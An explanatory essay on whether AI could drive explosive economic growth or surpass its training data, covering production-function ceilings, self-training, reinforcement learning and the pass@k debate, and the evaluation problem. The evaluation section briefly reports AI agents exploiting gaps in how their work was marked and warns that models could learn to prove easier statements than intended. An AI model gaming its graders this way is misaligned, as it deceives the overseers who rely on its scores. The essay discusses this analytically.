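Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, think intelligence can do rather little to make up for a shortage of physical inputs. Their 2025 paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, treats the two as complements, meaning that both are needed and more of one yields little without more of the other. A better recipe improves dinner, but the cook still needs food and a stove. Their physical sector includes any work that has to happen in person, even if it takes a lot of thought, as surgery and classroom teaching do.

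A simple example shows what follows. Let *I* be the amount of intelligence, *P* the amount of physical input, and *Y* the output:

Y = 1 / (0.5/I + 0.5/P)

If both inputs are 1, output is 1. If *P* stays at 1, output rises to about 1.82 when *I* is 10 and 1.98 when *I* is 100. As *I* grows without limit, the term 0.5/*I* approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5 = 2, so more intelligence alone can't more than double output.

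That ceiling depends heavily on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. The general version of the formula is

Y = (0.5 I^ρ + 0.5 P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

and the example above has ρ = −1, so σ = 0.5.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the intelligence | Output with unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
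| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, there is always a ceiling, but at 0.9 it is so high that it would hardly matter. People can therefore disagree about whether AI will transform the economy because they assume modestly different elasticities. Kording and Marinescu base their value on research into how easily machines replace workers in manufacturing, where the elasticity is below 1. Nobody has shown that the same value holds for intelligence and physical inputs in the whole economy, and Kording complains in *Intelligence saturation* that nobody is measuring it.

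They also offer some historical evidence. Computers and the internet added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth, although computing power became vastly cheaper. In a US survey from late 2024, generative AI saved workers about 1.4 per cent of their time on average. Both findings fit their theory, but they may simply reflect that the machines of the time could do only a small part of what people do. Neither finding shows what would happen if AI could do all of it.

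The example's most questionable assumption is that the physical input, *P*, stays fixed. With σ = 0.5 and unlimited intelligence, output is always twice *P*, so it grows as fast as *P*. If robots doubled *P* every year, output would rise from 2 to 16 in three years. In a more modest case, a hundredfold increase in intelligence leads to machines that raise *P* from 1 to 10, and output is about 18, compared with 1.98 if *P* stays at 1.

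Readers of both authors' articles made this objection. One pointed out that AI could design robots and the factories to make them, and another said that intelligence may currently limit robots more than hardware does. If so, better AI would raise *P* directly by making existing machines useful for more tasks.

Kording and Marinescu treat physical capital as nearly stationary because it has grown slowly. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, halving roughly every 13 years. But Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs have recently fallen by 40 per cent a year. The 30-year record is better evidence about ordinary conditions, but Binder's figures are more relevant if robots can replace workers and investors are building them as fast as possible. Even then, *P* would take several years to double at first, so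 intelligence could increase enormously while output stayed close to the ceiling.

### Delays that intelligence cannot remove

Some physical processes take time however many robots are available. This slows learning much more than production. If a tank of chemicals takes three days to react, a company can double its output by installing a second tank. But if a chemist has to see the result of one reaction before choosing the next, 20 rounds take 60 days, and extra tanks help only if she can test several possibilities at once.

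Slow construction would postpone an industrial explosion but not prevent one. Körding and Marinescu point out in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* that manufacturing projects worth over $100 million take 25.6 months on average. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so much of that time is avoidable, though concrete still needs weeks to reach its full strength. Builders use materials gradually, so Binder counts only about half of the construction time as delay, which makes today's average delay about a year. If all new equipment took that long to come into use, and half of output still went into investment, energy production would take 5.8 years to double instead of 4.3.

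Clinical trials are mainly a learning problem. Körding and Marinescu note that new cures require trials on people, whose number grows slowly. A better planner could need fewer trials. Suppose each trial takes two years and one candidate drug in ten works. Testing candidates one after another would take 20 years on average to find one that works. If AI could choose candidates so well that one in two worked, the average would fall to four years, but it could never fall below the two years that a single trial takes.

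Researchers could instead test all ten drugs at once, which would need about ten times as many volunteers. They could also use early signs of success, such as a change in the blood, but someone first has to follow patients long enough to learn that the early sign predicts recovery. Choosing better drugs to test also depends on what earlier experiments have shown about the body. AI could probably learn much more from existing data, and this may be where it saves the most time.

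### If office work is automated and manual work is not

During the Covid-19 pandemic, up to 60 per cent of workers could do their jobs remotely. If we use that share as the weight of intelligence in the example, leaving 0.4 for physical inputs, the ceiling on output rises from 2 to 2.5. Output two and a half times as large would be an enormous change, but growth would not keep accelerating. Software, designs and legal advice could become almost free while houses and hip operations remained expensive.

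Many office workers would look for physical jobs. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) predicts that AI will complement rather than replace workers in construction, agriculture and healthcare delivery, at least in the near term. Kording and Marinescu describe two opposing effects on physical workers' pay. Cheap intelligence makes each worker more productive, which raises wages, but more workers have to share a limited supply of tools and machines, which lowers wages. In their main simulation, wages rise and then fall. Marinescu has said that wage growth may slow once AI does about a third of cognitive tasks (Penn SP2, *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*).

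That outcome is not inevitable. In their model, if the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation of office work and then level off. Automation can reduce wages in the model only if the share of workers in physical jobs rises, so a rise in that share would be a useful early warning. The model assumes that people can move freely between office and physical work. But an accountant who loses their job would need time to train as an electrician, so experienced electricians might do very well at first. If an AI could guide the accountant through each repair, more people could do the work and the electricians would lose much of that advantage.

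Binder expects investors to compete for construction workers and machinery as soon as robot factories become profitable, so more people might work in factories while the robots that would replace them were being built. The prices of physical goods would probably rise, because materials would go into new factories instead of consumer products. According to *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages would then depend on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation. New machines raise the value of the jobs that people still do, but in the paper's simulations wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation.

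## How can a model do more than its training data shows?

Robots would take years to multiply, so a quick jump from human-level AI to superintelligence would have to come mainly from software. Language models can outperform the people they learn from, even though they learn mostly by imitation and a perfect imitator would make human mistakes and know only what people know. The simplest way they can do this is by averaging out people's mistakes.

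### Averaging out human errors

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on written records of chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated 1000 or below, who are fairly weak amateurs, and two others with limits of 1300 and 1500. They gave the models no board or rules, and trained them only to predict the next character of a game's record. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of roughly 1500, but the model limited to 1500 did no better than the players in its training data.

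To see how a model can beat its teachers, suppose that in some position four players in ten find the best move and the other six each make a different blunder. A model that copies these frequencies exactly will play the best move 40 per cent of the time. Its users can make it favour the likelier moves by lowering a setting called the temperature, τ, which changes each move's probability *p* to

p^(1/τ) / Σ p^(1/τ)

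At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5 the model plays the best move 73 per cent of the time, at τ = 0.25 about 98 per cent, and close to zero practically always. In effect, the players vote on every move. This only helps if they make different mistakes. If the six weaker players all made the same blunder, a model with τ close to zero would practically always make it too.

Zhang and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a model which reproduces its teachers' average behaviour can't beat the best of them, but that it sometimes can at a low temperature. The model can also play both openings and endgames well if one teacher knows openings and another knows endgames. In the experiments, a very low temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points in the average position, but by more than five in some. This fits the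 idea that weak players often move sensibly until they make one serious mistake.

The researchers think the 1500 model failed to improve because better players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer individual errors to cancel out. They found less variety in the stronger players' games, though three datasets can't establish the cause. They also say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. An AI accountant that improved this way might make fewer mistakes than any accountant it learned from, yet know nothing that accountants don't.

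### Learning a rule that covers harder cases

A pupil who learns column addition on three-digit numbers can use it on 30-digit numbers. A model that learned the same rule could also go beyond its training examples, but ordinary transformers often fail to.

Sometimes the training data doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct rule. In an experiment in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024), the rule changed once a sequence passed a certain length. A model trained only on shorter sequences learned a simpler rule that fitted them all, then wrongly applied it to longer ones. No learner could have been expected to do better, because the shorter sequences contained no evidence of the change.

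Transformers can also fail when the rule stays the same and only the sequence length changes. *Sequence Length is a Domain* (2021) reports that they did badly even on short sequences if those lengths were missing from the training data. The models had evidently not learned the task separately from its length, whereas a person who can copy sentences of 5 and 15 words can also copy one of 10.

The way a problem is written can matter as much as the problem itself. In ordinary addition, changing the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the answer, as 4,444 + 5,555 = 9,999 but 4,444 + 5,556 = 10,000. A model that writes its answer from left to right therefore has to consider every column before it writes the first digit. If the numbers are reversed, with the units first, each step needs only two digits and a carry, however long the numbers are. *Transformers Can Achieve Length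 Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) found a format and a way of marking each digit's position that let transformers add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training. But the results varied widely with the model's random initial weights and the order of its training data.

Theorists have begun to explain which tasks models can still do when inputs are longer than those in training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) developed a theory that correctly predicted success and failure on a range of simple tasks. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) proved for some simplified transformers that a model will handle longer inputs if its internal behaviour on them can be simulated by its behaviour on the shorter ones it has seen. Reversed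 addition plausibly meets this condition, because each step is the same at any length. Making models bigger may not be enough. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), the scaling laws that forecast a model's average prediction error do not forecast whether it will handle longer inputs.

### Self-training from easy to hard problems

Even a small amount of extrapolation can be useful if a model can repeat it. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used the following procedure:

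1. Train a model on easy problems with correct answers, such as two million sums of numbers with up to 16 digits.
2. Give it 50,000 slightly harder problems, here sums with 17 digits, and record its answers.
3. Discard answers that are probably wrong, without looking at the correct ones.
4. Train the model further on the original examples and its own remaining answers.
5. Make the problems slightly harder and repeat from step 2.

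The model had only 14 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than a large language model has. It never received a correct answer to any problem harder than those in the first step.

| Task | Hardest problems with correct answers | Hardest problems solved reliably | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying a string | 10 characters | Over 120 characters | None |
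| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | About 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 10 by 10 digits | Length and voting |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 steps | About 30 steps | Voting |

The main result in the paper's abstract is going from 10-digit to 100-digit addition, but the detailed experiment that reached 100 digits started from 16 digits.

The length filter works because most wrong answers to unfamiliar problems are too short. The model tends to drop digits or skip a step of its working, so Lee and colleagues removed answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch. For voting, they trained several models with different random starting numbers and kept an answer only if enough of them agreed. The five models multiplied a five-digit number by a six-digit number correctly 31 per cent of the time on average. When at least four gave the same answer, that answer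 was right 93.3 per cent of the time.

Voting discards a lot of problems. If the five models' successes were independent, at least four of them would be right on only about 3.5 per cent of problems. This hardly matters for multiplication, since a computer can generate as many problems as anyone wants. It would matter more in a field with few suitable problems, especially if the models mostly agreed on the easiest ones.

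Checking a path through a maze is much easier than finding one, so in the maze experiments the researchers also tried filtering with a program that checked whether each move was legal and the path ended in the right place. Voting among three models worked about as well as this checker. Agreement among models can therefore sometimes replace a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct without needing the correct answer in advance.

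### How errors accumulate

Without a filter, accuracy collapsed in the harder experiments. After seven rounds of unfiltered self-training, the model got only 13.7 per cent of six-by-six-digit multiplications right. Wrong answers in one round become training examples for the next, which leads to more wrong answers. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche.

A simple example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model with perfect training data gets 2 per cent of slightly harder problems wrong, and each percentage point of errors in its newest training data adds 1.5 points to its error rate in the next round. If *e* is the error rate in one round, the rate in the next is

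0.02 + 1.5e

The error rates in the first seven rounds are then 2, 5, 9.5, 16, 26, 42 and 64 per cent, and by the eighth round nearly every answer is wrong.

Now suppose three models answer each problem, and the researchers use the majority's answer. If the models make mistakes independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3e² − 2e³. When each model is wrong 2 per cent of the time, this is only about 0.12 per cent. The error rate in the next round is

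0.02 + 1.5(3e² − 2e³)

which comes to 2.2 per cent in the second round and stays there. This is even a little pessimistic, because two models that are both wrong about a long sum will rarely give the same wrong answer.

Shared mistakes are a problem here, as they were for a crowd of copies. In this example, if more than about two thirds of each model's mistakes were shared by all three models, the error rate would start to climb again. Lee and colleagues' models differed only in their random starting numbers and their self-generated data, and those differences were enough for arithmetic. But models that had all learned the same misconception from the internet would agree on it.

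The researchers also added artificial mistakes to the training data to see how many the process could tolerate. Realistic mistakes, such as missing digits or digits that were off by one, did more harm than random numbers. Models tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five. But when the researchers retested a model on problems it had answered wrongly in earlier rounds, its accuracy fell with further training, so it was memorising its errors while still getting better at new problems.

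### When progress became exponential

At first, Lee and colleagues made the problems one digit longer in each round. As the model trained on longer numbers, the number of extra digits it could handle beyond its training data grew roughly linearly from round to round. They therefore let the model train on every new length it could already handle with over 99 per cent accuracy, and the length of the problems it could solve then grew exponentially.

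Suppose a model can always solve problems 10 per cent longer than its longest training examples. Getting from 16 digits to 100 would take 84 rounds if it added one digit per round, but only about 20 if it used its full range each time, since 16 × 1.1²⁰ ≈ 108. The acceleration in multiplication was smaller, with the model taking 19 rounds instead of 41 to reach ten-by-ten digits. Larger models that had already trained on ordinary text accelerated faster than the small one.

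The researchers used the correct answers to decide which lengths of addition problem the model could handle. Someone using the method on unsolved problems would need another way to decide. The method also needs problems sorted by difficulty, and nobody has a good measure of difficulty for most real work. Finally, the model has to get at least some slightly harder problems right. It couldn't do this for multiplication without written intermediate steps, so self-training had no correct answers to build on.

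### Self-play and search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, learned chess and Go without any human games. It started with the rules and a neural network that played at random. For each position, the network gave every legal move a probability and estimated who would win. AlphaZero used these estimates to search the most promising continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network alone.

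The program played both sides of each game. Training then adjusted the network so that its first guess came closer to the move the search had chosen, and its estimate to the game's actual result. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a 2 per cent probability, but the search finds that it forces checkmate in four moves. Training raises that probability, so when a similar position arises, the network suggests the sacrifice immediately and the search can spend its time looking further ahead.

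Search can go far beyond averaging because, unlike a vote among human players, it can select a move that none of them would play. Zhang and colleagues note that AlphaZero far surpassed Stockfish, previously the strongest chess engine. Self-play also avoids two problems with Lee and colleagues' method. Nobody has to arrange the games in order of difficulty, since the opponent is always exactly as strong as the player. And mistakes don't build up in the same way, because the rules determine who won each game. If the network wrongly rates a type of position as winning, it will lose games from it, and training on those losses will correct that rating.

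Learning by trial and error is much harder in language than in Go. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model has vastly more possible actions than a Go player. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, while a model writing a proof picks from tens of thousands of tokens at every step. If the model started with random text, it would almost never write a valid proof, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Developers therefore start with a model that has already been trained on human writing. This makes correct answers common enough to find, but it may also keep the model close to the kinds of reasoning that people have written down.

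### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for attempts that a verifier or a stored answer shows to be correct. A common method called GRPO scores each attempt by comparing it with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If one of eight attempts is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct attempt scores 2.65 and each wrong one scores −0.38. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempt more likely and the steps in the wrong ones slightly less likely. But if all eight attempts are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

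So this method can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether it only makes existing abilities more reliable or can also create new ones.

### The dispute over new abilities

The usual test is called pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

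In practice researchers don't know *p*. They make *n* attempts, count the correct ones, *c*, and work out how often a random selection of *k* attempts would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With *k* = 1 this measures how reliable a model is. With *k* in the hundreds, it measures roughly how many problems the model can solve at all. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, the trained model should beat the base model (the same model before this training) even at large *k*.

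Yue and colleagues found the opposite. They trained a model with seven billion adjustable numbers on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

These two trends are compatible. A base model that solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 5 per cent and a pass@256 of almost 100 per cent. If training raises its success rate to 90 per cent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent while pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

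Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger models and on programming and visual problems. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, one base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems given enough attempts. The trained version could solve 19, all of which were among the 23. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of them, so lucky guesses don't explain its successes. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports similar results for two smaller models.

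Rare successes are easy to lose in training. A base model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will fail all eight training attempts about 92 per cent of the time, although it would have about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the fall in pass@k to problems like this. While training concentrates on problems the model often solves, it can lose the unusual reasoning that solved the harder ones.

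That explanation also gives defenders of reinforcement learning a reply. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a model may have learned something new even if its total pass@256 falls, because losses on some problems can hide gains on others. They found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number of others became unsolvable. Judged by pass@256, much of the later training seems to have been harmful. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent, while pass@1 rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent. When the researchers trained the model only on problems it had not yet solved, where it could learn only which answers to avoid, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base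 model's.

For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen the language in training. A small model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems from one family of these puzzles and solved none. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as expected when every attempt gets the same score. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model began to solve a few puzzles completely, and they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent.

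The base model had no successes in 12,800 attempts, which suggests an average success rate below about 0.02 per cent. It might have solved one of these puzzles eventually, but training made success thousands of times more likely. Partial credit also gave the model information that a right-or-wrong mark would not. This is a good reason to doubt that the method would work where nobody can measure partial progress, but it doesn't make the ability any less new.

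Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of ability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, taken literally, this can never happen, because a language model gives every text some tiny probability. That paper instead measures what a model can solve in a large but limited number of attempts. Given 4,096 attempts at each of 30 competition problems, a model trained with the paper's own method solved three that neither the base model nor a version trained with ordinary GRPO did.

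Greater reliability can also give a model a new ability when a task has many steps. A base model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete a 50-step problem about once in 70,000 attempts, since 0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000014. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99 per cent, it will succeed 61 per cent of the time. No single step is new, but the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the apparent emergence of abilities this way. The explanation makes much of the dispute less important for long projects, where even a small error rate on each step greatly reduces the chance of success.

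The newest large comparison still supports the sceptics about existing training methods. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from finishing an answer within the allowed length or from being right more often. Solving problems that the earlier version had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5 per cent of these successes held up. But all 20 had started from models that could already reason at length, often because they had learned from a stronger model's answers. The comparison would miss any new abilities that reinforcement learning had given the stronger model.

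The same problem affects one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, increases the number of problems the weaker model can solve, and they contrast this with reinforcement learning. But their teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that a model can learn new abilities from a teacher, but it doesn't show how the teacher got them.

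What reinforcement learning adds seems to depend heavily on the model's starting point. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that it only made a model more reliable if the model had already studied worked solutions. Applied directly to an early version of the model, it also raised pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. *KARL* (2026) reports gains at every number of attempts for AI agents that search for information. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that new behaviour is most likely to appear near the limit of what a model can already do. Lee and colleagues' self-training also worked near that limit.

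### Combining skills and finding new strategies

Models could go well beyond their training data if they learned to combine familiar skills in new ways. Reinforcement learning can teach this, but usually only if the model already has some experience of combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen some two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that had learned the individual skills but never seen them combined did not improve. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on two-part mathematics problems raised one model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 per cent. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on a number puzzle could solve larger puzzles that needed new arrangements of the same operations, although they remained weak at some arrangements.

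Problems that need a different kind of solution are much harder. *OMEGA* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that the methods they had practised could not solve. Even after reinforcement learning, the models' accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness when models wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. After training, the models could handle harder versions of the task and some new combinations of moving parts. They did worst when a special starting position made the ball repeat its path forever, so the best approach was to notice the pattern instead of calculating every bounce.

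## Could learning from easy or human-made data lead to superintelligence?

Extrapolation means performing correctly outside the range of the training data. The argument that it could lead to an intelligence explosion is that a model that solves problems slightly harder than those it trained on can then train on its own solutions. If it could keep doing this, people would need to supply only the easy problems at the start, and their own abilities would not limit the model's.

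### A climb with no human ceiling

Lee and colleagues' small transformers got from 16-digit to 100-digit addition by training on their own answers, and AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without human games. An optimist can fairly ask why the same process shouldn't work for proofs, programs and eventually scientific theories.

The speed of the climb depends on how much each round adds. Let *L* be the length of the hardest problem the model can reliably solve, and *g* the fraction by which a round of training extends it:

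Lₙ₊₁ = Lₙ(1 + gₙ)

If *L* starts at 1 and the first round adds 10 per cent, everything depends on what happens to *g* afterwards.

| Gain per round | *L* after 10 rounds | *L* after 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by a fifth each round | 9.5 | about 86,000 | Explodes |
| Stays at 10 per cent | 2.6 | 6.7 | Grows at a steady rate |
| Shrinks by a fifth each round | 1.54 | 1.62 | Stalls at 1.63 |

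Early results are a poor guide to which row applies, because after two rounds *L* would be 1.23, 1.21 or 1.19, and no real experiment could easily tell these values apart.

Rounds may also get slower, because harder problems usually take longer to attempt and mark. If each round took 10 per cent longer than the one before, the model in the middle row would improve only linearly, with L = 1 + t/10, where *t* is the time elapsed, measured in lengths of the first round. A company could avoid the slowdown by adding computers, but progress would then depend on the supply of chips.

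Lee and colleagues' experiments look most like the middle row. But long addition uses the same rule at every length, while a harder engineering problem may need an idea that can't be learned from easier ones. If so, gains would shrink. They could instead grow if each new skill combines usefully with all the earlier ones.

### Does the climb need a verifier?

The climb doesn't strictly need a verifier, since Lee and colleagues got good results by keeping answers on which several models agreed. But an imperfect filter becomes less useful as problems get harder. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are correct, *a* the chance that the filter accepts a correct answer, and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

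pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a filter accepts 95 per cent of correct answers (*a* = 0.95) and 5 per cent of wrong ones (*b* = 0.05). When half the model's answers are correct, 95 per cent of the accepted answers are correct. When only 1 per cent of the model's answers are correct, that share falls to 16 per cent, so most of the new training data is wrong. To restore it to 95 per cent, the filter would have to accept only about one wrong answer in 2,000.

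Mathematics has a filter that strict for proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Proofs in ordinary prose are much harder to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a challenge with ten research-level problems and says it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

Most desk work has a part that a computer can check and a part that it can't.

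| Desk work | Quick to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether a formal proof is valid | Whether the theorem is worth proving |
| Programming | Whether the code passes its tests | Whether people will find the program useful |
| AI research | Whether a change raises a test score | Whether the test measures the right ability |
| Bookkeeping | Whether the accounts balance | Whether a dinner was really a business expense |
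| Law | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether an argument will persuade a judge |
| Management | Whether a project is on time | Whether another plan would have worked better |

Chan and colleagues expect this kind of learning to suit AI research well, because AI agents can quickly test a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress. If a program takes ten seconds to test, one computer can run about three million tests a year. Management is poorly suited to this kind of learning. A company that hires 50 people a year gets only 50 results, most of them months later, and never learns how the rejected candidates would have done.

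### Does skill carry over to work that nobody can check?

Getting better at mathematics and programming might be enough for superintelligence if the skills learned were general. A model that practises proofs learns to break a problem into parts, notice contradictions and abandon an approach that isn't working, all of which managers also need to do.

The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points. Mathematicians generally believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but in 2026 an OpenAI model found an infinite family of better ones. OpenAI says this was a general-purpose reasoning model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. This suggests that general training can produce specialist results, although a general-purpose reasoning model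 has probably had plenty of practice at mathematics. The optimist, however, needs transfer in the opposite direction, from subjects where answers can be checked to everything else.

Transfer seems incomplete even between subjects that both have good verifiers. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. Astra may still be an excellent programmer, but if skill transferred fully between the two subjects, the best model at mathematics should also be the best at programming. Chan and colleagues likewise think that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general.

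Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to rely more on real-world feedback, which may be slow, noisy or expensive. Business judgement has a similar problem, because a company's records show only what happened after the decisions it made. Skill learned from mathematics probably transfers well to the reasoning in business judgement, but much less to predicting how a particular group of employees will react to a merger.

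### The supply of text

Subjects without good verifiers depend more on human writing, and developers are running out of it. Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress past 2028. This limit, which researchers call the data wall, can arrive suddenly. If developers had used only a tenth of all useful text but needed 2.5 times as much each year, they would run out in two and a half years. People may also struggle to write good demonstrations of work beyond human ability.

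Models can write an unlimited amount of text, but training on it carelessly makes the next model worse. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that repeated training on a model's own output leads to a plateau and even to degeneration, an effect known as model collapse. It can happen even when every sentence is true, because rare information disappears. Imagine that one text in 100 mentions a certain rare disease, and that a developer trains a new model on 100 texts written by the old one. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

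0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37 per cent. If that happens, the new model never learns of the disease and can't pass it on, so the loss is permanent. Real datasets are vastly larger, but they also contain facts that are vastly rarer.

Developers can prevent this loss by keeping the original human text in the training data. They can also improve a model's answers before training on them. Genewein and colleagues suggest having the model use extra computation to find a better answer than its first, then training the next model to produce that answer directly, much as AlphaZero learned from its own search. With many millions of users asking questions, this could produce a lot of training data just beyond the model's current ability, as long as a person or a program can recognise the better answers.

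Simulated worlds are another source of training data. Google DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks. The tasks had simple rules, and the difficulty came from the increasingly complex behaviour of the other agents. A company with a good simulator can produce more experience by running more computers, which is why Genewein and colleagues think a lack of data may slow AI down without stopping it. This is convincing for games and programming, but less so for areas like diplomacy, where nobody knows the rules well enough to write the simulator.

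### The evaluation problem

A company with unlimited data would still need to know whether each new model was better than the last, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. It would need tests that measure general intelligence, still work when a model is better than any person, and keep up as models improve. Without such tests, self-improvement could stall or go wrong, because training would reward whatever raised the model's scores, whether or not it made the model more intelligent. Groups of AI agents have already exploited gaps in how their work was marked, as the agents at the simulated mathematics conference did.

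People can't mark work they don't understand, and older models may be no better at it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about one of the high-profile results from a newer OpenAI model, called it "a serious hallucination". Either the newer model made a mistake or the older one couldn't follow the argument, and a non-expert has no way to tell which.

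One possible solution is to automate the tests. A model could set problems for another to solve, or two models could compete, so that the tests got harder as the models improved. Competition works in chess because winning is the whole aim of the game, but the winner of a debate may just be the more persuasive speaker. Another solution is to judge AI by open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which are hard to fake but give feedback rarely and slowly.

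Even in formal proof, a person still has to check that the statement being proved is the intended one, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement written in the code. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch was probably harmless in this case, but if no person read the results during training, a model could learn to prove easier statements than the ones its developers intended.

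### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors at Google DeepMind, has hypothesized that AI trained mainly on human writing can absorb and recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. If it exists, current models may be superhuman only in speed and memory.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on as much text as they use today, but the text contains only the scientific knowledge that people had before Isaac Newton. The model would know nothing of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

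They are probably right, but nobody alive in 1600 could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. People took about three centuries to get there, with the help of telescopes, accurate clocks and thousands of experiments. A fairer question is whether the model could take the next step, such as finding Newton's laws from Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's work on falling bodies.

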